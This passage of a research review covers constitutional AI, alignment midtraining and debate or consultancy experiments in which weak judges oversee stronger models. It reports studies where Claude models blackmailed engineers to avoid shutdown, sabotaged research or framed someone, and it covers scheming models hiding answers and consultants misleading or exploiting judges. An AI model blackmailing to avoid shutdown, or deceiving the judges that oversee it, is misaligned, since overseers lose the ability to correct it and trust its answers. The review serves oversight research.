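The researchers then chose the reversed-preference constitution that had worked best in training and gave it to two Claude models.

| Annotator | Without the constitution | With the constitution |
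|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% |

The same text added about 44 points for GPT-4o, 35 for Opus and 23 for Haiku. All three could clearly use the information in it, but how much it helped depended on the annotator. Capability alone doesn't explain the differences, since Opus was the stronger Claude model but ended up no better than Haiku. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had written the rules, and the procedure had selected them for working well with GPT-4o. The sample was also small, so the gap between GPT-4o and Opus amounts to about seven of 65 pairs.

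Written principles can help a weaker annotator when it has no strong preference to overcome. On artificial preferences such as cats over dogs and green over blue, GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement rose from 38% to 87% when it was given a constitution. The rules were tested on the same pairs they were derived from, so the result shows that the model could apply the rules but not that they would generalise.

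### Training data that Claude wrote

A more direct test is to have the same model write training answers with and without principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this in a study of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions by a model working as an agent. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

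The researchers first used Claude to generate similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with a short statement of principles in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The statements they tried covered values such as transparency, respect for rules and leaving final decisions to people. They deleted the statement before training, so Sonnet 4 learned only from the answers. With the best statement, the rate fell to about 3%.

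Both datasets showed only good behaviour, and the results were similar when the researchers cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each. They call the answers written without added principles "on-policy", which implies that the model being trained wrote them, so Sonnet 4 probably wrote the answers in both conditions. If so, the 12-point improvement came from the instructions and not from a stronger model.

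It is less clear which part of the instructions mattered. The answers written under the principles contained more reasoning about ethics, so a request to think carefully might have produced some of the same benefit without stating any values.

In Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient dataset, Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the dilemmas that resembled the test. Sonnet 4 wrote this data too. The researchers chose it over Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove, so they put the teacher model's behaviour ahead of its capability.

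In the last step, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to match that section more closely. Leaving out this step raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%. But the step adds a second draft as well as a section of the constitution, and the prompt for the first draft had already encouraged answers in line with the constitution. The researchers do not report a test in which the same model rewrote the answers without seeing the text, so much of the gain could come from the second draft.

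Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents Claude wrote in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, which discussed the constitution or showed AIs acting on it. Together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The baseline model had none of this training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the principles from the effect of extra text by Claude. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might be sufficient.

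### Changing only the principles

Other experiments on this kind of document training, often called midtraining, have changed the principles and kept the rest of the process the same. In a toy example from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), one model was trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by support for America. Both then learned from identical examples of those preferences. Each model applied the value from its own documents more widely, so the difference between the models came from the documents.

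*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test built around a fictional job of assigning crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about a charter for sharing out work fairly, and others read documents about maximising profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after reading the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after reading the profit documents.

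The effect was fragile. When the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. The documents also only partly taught rules that the examples left out. Even when every example followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air obeyed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% after training on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

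OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a negative result in March 2026. Models trained on documents about aligned AI and models trained on documents about misaligned AI had similar scores on realistic chat and agent tests. The documents did affect behavior in settings close to those they described, but these effects tended to disappear after the models were later trained to reason.

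### A labeller without the principles

None of these studies trained one model on harm labels made with a constitution and another on labels the same labeller made without one. Findeis and colleagues compared the labels themselves. They derived principles from 100 human judgements of harmlessness, then tested GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 new pairs of answers. It agreed with people more often when given the principles than when given a default prompt. But the default prompt asked for the best answer, not the least harmful one, so the principles may have helped simply by specifying which quality to judge.

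A repeat of the 2022 experiment would need two versions without the constitution. In one, the feedback model would choose the better answer, and in the other it would choose the less harmful answer with no further guidance. The answer pairs, feedback model and reinforcement learning would stay the same. If the second version matched the full constitution, the 16 principles would have added nothing to harmlessness beyond naming the goal. They could still be useful as a public statement of that goal that developers can edit without collecting new labels.

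*MedConstBench* (2026), a medical ethics benchmark, compares prompting a model with a constitution to prompting it without one. A constitution passes the selection rule for a given model only if no principle's score falls more than 0.1 below the no-constitution baseline, and it is possible that none passes. Bai and colleagues had no equivalent baseline for training.

The results so far suggest that a constitution helps most when developers want something the model would not choose by default, such as the charter's way of assigning crews. For obvious harms, a capable labeller may need little more instruction than the word "harmful".

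## Debate with strong debaters and weaker judges

Debate is meant for an overseer who is weaker than the model, whereas in constitutional AI the model that applies the principles is usually about as capable as the model it corrects. In most debate experiments, researchers assign two copies of a model different answers to a question with two possible answers. The copies argue over a fixed number of rounds, and each can read what the other wrote in earlier rounds. A judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have found an error alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out.

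Researchers usually compare debate with assigned consultancy, in which they give a single model (the consultant) the correct answer to defend half the time and a wrong one the other half. The consultant tries to convince the judge, who can ask it questions but doesn't know whether its answer is correct.

### Stories the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories. The stories were typically about 7,000 tokens long, and only the debaters and consultants could read them. The researchers kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and gave the judge a choice between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A tool marked quotes in the arguments as verified if they matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes.

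In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not read the story either, picked the version that seemed most persuasive. Both methods ran for three rounds. Arguments were limited to 900 words in total because model judges tend to favour longer ones.

| Judge | Unaided | Assigned consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
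| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

When the reference is the judge who can read the story, model judges recovered only about 0.13 of the gap with consultancy ((54 − 48) / (92.5 − 48)), compared with 0.62 with debate.

The values for human judges are less certain, because Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the story. The 89% comes from annotators in an earlier study, who answered a set that included less clear-cut questions. If people with the story would also score 89% here, debate recovered 0.97 of the gap and consultancy 0.62. If they would score 100%, those values fall to 0.70 and 0.45.

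Debate added 28 points for both human and model judges, although the humans started 12 points higher. Consultancy added 18 points for humans but only 6 for models. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore much larger with model judges, mainly because consultants could mislead them easily.

GPT-4-Turbo was both the debater and the strongest model judge, so the debater would also have scored roughly 92.5% by answering the questions itself. An overseer who could trust those answers would have lost about 17 points by holding a debate with a model judge instead.

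### Evidence, debaters and judges

In debates about a story the judge can't read in full, the judge sees quotes from the story as well as the debaters' arguments. Khan and colleagues tested debates with only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judges were most accurate with only quotes and least accurate with only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy because it helped the model defending the wrong answer. They still used both in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read.

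Human judges' mistakes also suggest that evidence mattered most. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes poorly. In 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent helps because it has a reason to quote the passages a dishonest consultant leaves out.

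The evidence that the back-and-forth helped is weaker. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Still, debate and consultancy used the same model, the same story and the same total word limit, so the difference between them must come from the method.

To measure the effect of debater strength, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. They varied how many arguments each debater wrote before a model picked the best, and whether it revised its arguments after criticism. The debaters played a tournament and received Elo ratings, which come from chess and need no answer key. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

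1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 when using the best of 16 arguments, and GPT-3.5 was rated −60 when using the best of 16. These ratings imply that GPT-4-Turbo has a 76% chance of winning a debate between them.

When debaters argued against copies of themselves, judges reached more accurate verdicts with higher-rated debaters. More persuasive debaters were better at defending both answers, but their advantage was larger for the correct one. Human judges were less accurate when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the debater.

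In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because selecting the most persuasive arguments mostly helped consultants who were defending wrong answers. Since a stronger auxiliary model improved accuracy in debate but reduced it in consultancy, auxiliary strength alone can't explain why debate did better.

The effects of debater strength and access to evidence are hard to fully separate, because stronger debaters also used longer quotes and more verified quotes. Debate may not help at all until debaters reach a minimum level of skill. Julian Michael, whose 2023 experiments with model debaters found no benefit, told Quanta Magazine that models had become good enough at debating for results to start appearing.

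The judge's ability mattered too. When Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater strength. Taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts raised its accuracy by 4 points in debate but slightly reduced it in consultancy. Pooling the verdicts of several people raised their accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The debaters stayed the same in all these comparisons, so researchers who upgraded the judge and debaters together could easily credit the debaters with part of the judge's improvement.

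### Questions without a hidden text

Hiding a story from the judge gives it less information than the debaters but doesn't make it less able. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested gaps in both information and ability, using nine tasks and 128 questions from each. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

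Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge: a story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a science question. Another five, which the paper calls closed tasks, had no such text and covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, general exam questions and graduate-level science. The ninth task used college-level questions with images.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. Its advantage over direct question answering, where the judge answers alone, depended mostly on whether the task included a text hidden from the judge. When it did, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all four judges did better than with debate when they could read the text themselves. On the closed tasks, which had no hidden text, the results were mixed.

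| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma may have been too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all. Even the GPT-3.5 result is fairly weak evidence, since a p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four judges. On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11).

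On closed tasks, the debaters had no extra information, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's score when answering alone is also the score for the auxiliary-alone condition. The weaker judges would have scored higher by copying its answers than by judging its debates.

The errors differed from those in Khan and colleagues' study. Kenton and colleagues read 12 formal logic debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of them the judge made a logical mistake, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. A stronger debater would probably not have helped, because the judge already had the argument it needed.

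Kenton and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts on tasks with a hidden text, but less consistently than in the earlier study. They found no clear trend on closed tasks. Selecting the best of four arguments seemed to make debaters more persuasive without making the judge noticeably more accurate. They suggest that debater strength matters more when the text is hidden because the judge depends on the debaters for information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later tried a different format for closed questions, in which a critic attacks an answer that the judge can see.

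### When the consultant chooses its answer

In assigned consultancy, the model must defend a wrong answer half the time, whereas a model in ordinary use gives the answer it rates as best, or at least the one it predicts people will accept. In March 2024, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed in *Open consultancy* letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. Roger argued that this could work even with a model that might be scheming against its overseers, as long as its developers trained it to be as convincing as possible.

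The choice of answer makes a large difference to the measured result. Let q be the share of questions on which the consultant would choose the correct answer. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and b the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one. Then

assigned consultancy accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − b)

open consultancy accuracy = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

A judge who always agrees with the consultant (a = b = 1) scores 50% in assigned consultancy and q in open consultancy. A less extreme judge, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.85, scores 55% in assigned consultancy and 87% in open consultancy when q = 0.9, although the judge and the consultant are the same in both.

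Kenton and colleagues measured open consultancy without running new conversations. They kept only the assigned consultancies in which the consultant was defending the answer it would have chosen itself. They also reused existing debates to measure open debate, and labelled the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own choice as the protagonist. The label doesn't change the transcript or the verdict, so accuracy in open debate was almost identical to accuracy in ordinary debate.

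Kenton and colleagues' first results for open consultancy were wrong. Weak judges on closed tasks appeared to do about as well with a consultant as alone. Roger, commenting on the blog version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found this surprising because the judges could have scored higher by trusting the consultant. The comment prompted Kenton and colleagues to check their code, and they found that it had kept the conversations in which the consultant was assigned the weak judge's own answer, instead of those in which it was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself.

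Corrected plots appeared on 11 July 2024. With the bug fixed, weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to roughly the consultant's own accuracy when it answered directly. This was higher than the judges' accuracy in open debate, which the correction did not affect.

Both sets of results fit the formula's prediction that judges who nearly always agree with the consultant will have an accuracy close to q. The bug had in effect set q to the judge's own accuracy, and the correction set it to the consultant's. The improvement over the unaided judge was therefore about the size of the capability gap between the two models, with little sign that judging added anything. A judge could also reach the same score by rejecting equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but deference is the simplest explanation, and people sometimes defer to a capable model too.

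The correction also weakens the case for debate as a way to get accurate answers from a strong model. Debate's large lead over assigned consultancy came partly from making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy did better when the consultant could choose its answer.

### Catching wrong answers and training on verdicts

Overall accuracy can hide the failures an overseer cares about most, so Kenton and colleagues looked separately at questions on which the strong model had chosen the wrong answer. Judges accepted that answer less often in debate than in open consultancy, because in debate an equally strong opponent argued against it, but they also rejected more of the strong model's correct answers.

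Using the same symbols for the strong model in a debate, a judge beats simple copying only if

(1 − q)(1 − b) > q(1 − a)

The left side is the share of questions on which the judge catches a wrong answer, and the right side is the share on which the judge rejects a correct one. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, rejecting 1% of its correct answers cancels the benefit of catching 9% of its wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time, the same rejection rate cancels the benefit of catching only 1.5%. Debate therefore looks worst on questions that the strong model usually gets right. An overseer might still accept lower average accuracy if a few undetected errors could do a lot of damage.

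Roger was not surprised that open consultancy missed the consultant's mistakes. Roger sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, which is useful when the model probably knows the answer and might hide it. Debate also offers some protection when the model is sincerely wrong, as long as the other copy of the model can argue well for the right answer.

The other defence concerns training. Researchers hope to use the judge's verdicts as rewards, so that models learn to give answers that hold up in a debate. For this purpose it matters how much more often a model wins when it defends the correct answer than when it defends a wrong one. In assigned consultancy this difference is

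a − b = 2 × accuracy − 1

and the same calculation works for debate between two copies of a model. For the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study, the difference is 0.08 with consultancy and 0.52 with debate. A judge who agrees with everything would produce a difference of zero. That judge could still score 90% in open consultancy with a good consultant, but the verdicts would give the consultant no reason to prefer true answers. Assigned consultancy is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model's help will be in use, but a reasonable test of how useful the judge's verdicts would be for training.

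Neither study trained its debaters. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments, and Kenton and colleagues wrote prompts and selected arguments. These methods can only approximate what a model would learn from thousands of verdicts. All the debaters had earlier training that encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues say that a full test would require training debaters on the judge's verdicts and checking whether judge accuracy rises with debating skill. Roger wanted a similar experiment with open consultancy, to see whether a consultant trained to convince the judge would start choosing answers that it thinks are wrong but easier to defend.

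### Debaters trained against copies of themselves

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters and consultants on QuALITY stories. Both started from a long-context version of Llama 3 8B. The model first learned to imitate speeches by people and GPT-4 models, then practised against a judge that never saw the stories.

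Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and fine-tuned it on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Fine-tuning made it less likely to agree by default, and its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. This made consultancy a tougher comparison for debate.

The training worked as follows:

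1. A debater argues against a copy of itself over two turns, and writes two alternative speeches each time it speaks.
2. The debate continues separately from each alternative, and the judge gives its confidence in the debater's answer at the end of every branch.
3. Each speech gets a score C, which is the judge's average confidence over the branches that contain it.
4. A modified form of DPO trains the model to prefer the better speech by a margin that depends on the two scores.

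Standard DPO records only which speech won. The modified version sets a target for how strongly the model should prefer speech 0 to speech 1:

P(speech 0 preferred) = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)), with γ = 7 for debate

If the judge's confidence is 0.7 after one speech and 0.5 after the other, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. The two speeches always defend the same answer, and the procedure never uses the answer key.

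Arnesen and colleagues tested the trained models on 433 questions. Debate training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants also made them more convincing, but it did not improve judge accuracy. The base model, judge and stories stayed the same throughout the debate training, and the imitation of GPT-4 came before the starting point of this comparison. The 4-point gain therefore came from the debate training, not from a stronger auxiliary model.

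Other conditions help to explain what debate contributed. Arnesen and colleagues took the trained consultants and varied how the judge saw their arguments.

| Condition | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Arguments for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Arguments for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Arguments for both answers together, written without seeing the other side | 75% |
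| Debate | Arguments for both answers, with a chance to reply | 77% |

These figures average over different stages of training. Seven of the nine points separating debate from single consultancy appeared when neither model had read an opponent's argument. The other two combine the effect of replies with any benefit of debate training, since the consultants had trained alone. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-turn debates. In this experiment, the judge seems to have gained more from seeing a case for both answers than from debaters exposing each other's errors, the mechanism in Irving and colleagues' original proposal.

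The opponent may have mattered more during training. By the end, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. The debaters' skills also carried over better to a new judge. Their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates in training, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Some consultants had apparently learned to exploit quirks of one judge, which is harder when an opponent presents better evidence.

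The judge could not read the stories, but it was a much more capable model than the debaters. Debate is meant for nearly the opposite situation, and this difference affects how judging a debate compares with copying the debater's answer. When Arnesen and colleagues let the debater choose which answer to defend, after imitation training but before self-play, it chose correctly 66% of the time. The judge scored 77% with debate, 11 points more than it would have by copying those choices. On the questions where the debater chose wrongly, the judge was right 65.7% of the time with debate, compared with 56.7% with single consultancy.

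The 66% may understate what the debater could do, because it was trained to defend answers rather than find them. The judge probably couldn't have reached 77% alone either, since model judges in Khan and colleagues' study were close to chance without the story. Most likely, the small model supplied quotes the judge couldn't otherwise see, and the judge reasoned about them better than the small model could.

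## Debate with a critic that checks a visible answer

In the hidden-text experiments, debaters helped mostly by quoting evidence. When the judge can already see everything, a second model has to help in some other way, such as finding a mistake the judge would have missed. Kenton and colleagues had mixed results on questions of this kind, with debaters who argued for rival answers. In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues tested a format with a single answer and a critic that checks it:

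1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a task.
2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, works through the solution and states whether it agrees or disagrees.
3. Each writes two speeches, without seeing the other's speech from the same round.
4. A weaker judge, who has the task, the solution and the whole exchange, labels the solution correct or incorrect.

Under its instructions, the critic wins when it agrees with a correct solution, so it has no reason to object to everything. The main baseline was open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In another baseline, the judge saw only the task and the solution, much like an ordinary LLM grader.

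The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from a few example grids and produce the exact output grid.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can still have a respectable accuracy. The F1 score for one class is

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

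where h counts the solutions that the judge correctly puts in the class, f those it wrongly puts there and m those it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100.

### Five pairings

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over open consultancy (macro-F1 points) |
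|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two are not, although the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more robust estimate.

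Judges improved mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. The Gemini judge wrongly accepted a solution on 18.3% of puzzles after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. The rate fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for the Opus judge and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen judge. Wrong rejections hardly changed. Fewer wrong acceptances would be useful in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work.

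One reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, so debate might look better only because it makes judges less agreeable. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing. Random verdicts with the same acceptance rates as the real judge would score only about 1 point higher in debate than in consultancy (49.8 against 48.7). Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three successful pairings and by about 1 point on the other two.

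### The critic's lead over the judge

The critic and proposer are copies of one model, so the critic can help only if that model is better at checking solutions than at producing them. This was true in every pairing. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the tasks, but as critics they were right about the proposer's solution 76% to 91% of the time. Debate still did not help two of the judges.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's lead is a better predictor. The lead is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the solution. The critic's scores below are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong stances.

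| Debater / judge | Critic's accuracy minus its solve rate | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge with solution only | Critic's lead | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 15.7 | 85.6 | 66.1 | +19.5 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 28.4 | 89.8 | 71.9 | +17.9 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 17.6 | 74.1 | 62.1 | +12.0 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 12.1 | 73.1 | 78.9 | −5.8 | 79.1 |
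| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 11.2 | 73.5 | 72.9 | +0.6 | 73.9 |

Debate helped when the critic led by 12 points or more and did not help when it led by less than a point or trailed. The researchers reject the gap between checking and solving as a predictor because it is positive in all five pairings. But the three pairings where debate helped also have the three largest gaps, so the size of the gap separates the same two groups. Five pairings are too few to choose between the two explanations.

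A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence for the critic's lead. The researchers kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates but replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B. The proposer and critic stayed the same, so the gap between checking and solving did not change, but the new judge was much better at assessing solutions on its own. They ran both judges with the original prompt and the simpler one.

| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
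|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | +7.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | +1.9 |

With the original prompt, using a stronger judge cut debate's gain from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the remaining gain was not significant (p = 0.12). Most of the benefit therefore depended on the critic being stronger than the judge, and debate added little when one model filled all three roles.

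Scores after debate stayed between 83.3 and 84.7, just below the critic's own score of 85.6. The gain from debate varied because the judges' scores without a critic varied.

The original prompt told the judge to trace an example, distrust the proposer's defence, demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Without these instructions, the 35B judge scored 8.2 points higher in consultancy, so about half of the 14-point gain came from the original prompt lowering the baseline. With the simpler prompt, gpt-oss-20B scored lower in every format, partly because it returned more verdicts that the software couldn't read. Debate did not help gpt-oss-20B with either prompt.

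### What the judge added to the critic's label

An overseer who has the critic's stance could simply adopt it, which is the auxiliary-alone condition for this format. On the three successful pairings, adopting it would have scored 85.6, 89.8 and 74.1. The judges scored 83.3, 90.6 and 77.3 after reading the debates. With the critic as the reference, they recovered 0.88, 1.04 and 1.27 of the gap.

The judges came within about 3 points of the critic, once below it and twice above. The two judges that did better had only about 120 puzzles each, too few for a difference of 1 to 3 points to be convincing, so there is no clear sign that a judge's verdict was more accurate than the critic's label.

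Judges didn't copy every label from the critic, though. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's recall, the share of solutions in a class that it labels correctly, separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong.

| Debater / judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
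| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

A judge who always copied the critic would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. These judges overruled some of the critic's mistakes and some of its correct stances. Solutions that fool the critic are probably harder to assess, so deference can't explain the whole drop in score. Even so, the researchers describe the judge's behaviour as "likely just rubber stamping".

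This is a serious weakness for oversight, since the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the solution. The judge is needed most when the critic is mistaken or dishonest, and these judges performed at about chance when the critic was mistaken. The experiment did not test dishonest critics. One reader of the post said the format sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. Another pointed out that the judge and critic always came from the same model family and might miss the same errors.

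### Judges that check and judges that summarise

Elasky and colleagues propose an explanation that depends on both the critic's lead and the judge treating the critic's statement as a claim to check. To measure the judge's part, they had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule.

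In the successful pairings, judges checked the answer in 78% to 100% of the reviewed verdicts, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge checked it in 67% to 82% of verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. Both judges tended to restate what the critic and proposer had written. No human verified the reviewer's classifications, but the drop for gpt-oss is much larger than the sampling error.

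It is harder to show that checking caused the gains. Both failed pairings lacked a judge that checked and a critic with a useful lead, so we can't tell from them whether either condition alone would have been enough. The 35B Qwen judge checked in 99% of its correct verdicts after consultancy and 98% after debate, yet its score was 14 points higher after debate. More frequent checking can't explain that rise, although the critic may have given the judge better things to check.

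The gpt-oss judge also did not simply defer to its critic. Copying the critic would have lowered its macro-F1 from 78.9 to about 73.1, but it scored 79.1 after debate.

The paper illustrates the difference with two programming problems, and the full transcripts in its appendix complicate both examples. In the example where debate succeeds, the task is to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. The proposer's code rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the code. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the code built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the code.

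The paper presents this as a judge confirming the critic's objection. In the transcript, however, the critic agrees with the proposer and calls the solution "definitively correct", so the judge got the right answer by overruling the critic's label. The critic had worked out the 2n − 1 bound while drafting its first speech, but kept its stance because it was instructed not to change position. The transcript includes this draft reasoning, and the judge may have found the clue there.

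Similarly, in one of the puzzles, the critic suspected that the proposer had wrongly copied the input grid into a second corner of the output, but then dropped the objection and agreed. The judge returned to the objection, compared the training examples and rejected the solution. In both cases the critic's reasoning was more useful than its label.

The failure comes from gpt-oss, on a problem about blocking grid points around a disc of radius n. The critic objected that the code gives the wrong answer for n = 0, and the judge was right to dismiss this objection. The code in the transcript contains the special case the judge cited, and the critic had described a different program. The paper wrongly sides with the critic and says the judge invented the special case.

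The code still failed the hidden tests, so the error must be in its formula for larger n, which the critic had endorsed. The judge missed the error because it used the same formula to compute the expected answer for n = 10. The critic's label was correct but its reason was false, and the judge would have reached the right verdict if it had copied the label. Independent checking helped in one problem and hurt in the other, which is consistent with judges scoring about the same as their critics overall.

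### Rebuttals, consultants and other baselines

Removing the speeches after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference for the successful pairings. Judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, removing them lowered the estimated debate cost per problem from about 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents, not counting the original solution.

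Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, so the researchers added a second consultant as a control on the Qwen code pairings. This consultant solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. Macro-F1 rose from 69.5 to 71.7 with the 35B judge, which was not significant, and fell from 69.4 to 63.8 with the 4B judge. On code, extra answers and advocacy did not substitute for a critic. The researchers did not run this control on the puzzles.

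Open consultancy can be a weak baseline, because hearing only the proposer's defence makes judges more willing to accept wrong solutions. This matters for three mathematics pairings that Elasky and colleagues added in June 2026.

| Debater / judge, mathematics | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
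| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The post counts the first two as successes. But gpt-oss did no better after debate than with the solution alone, so its 6.4-point gain over consultancy only undid the harm from the proposer's defence. The smallest judge did worse with debate than with no speeches. The successes on code and puzzles are better supported, with gains of 15 to 19 points over the solution alone.

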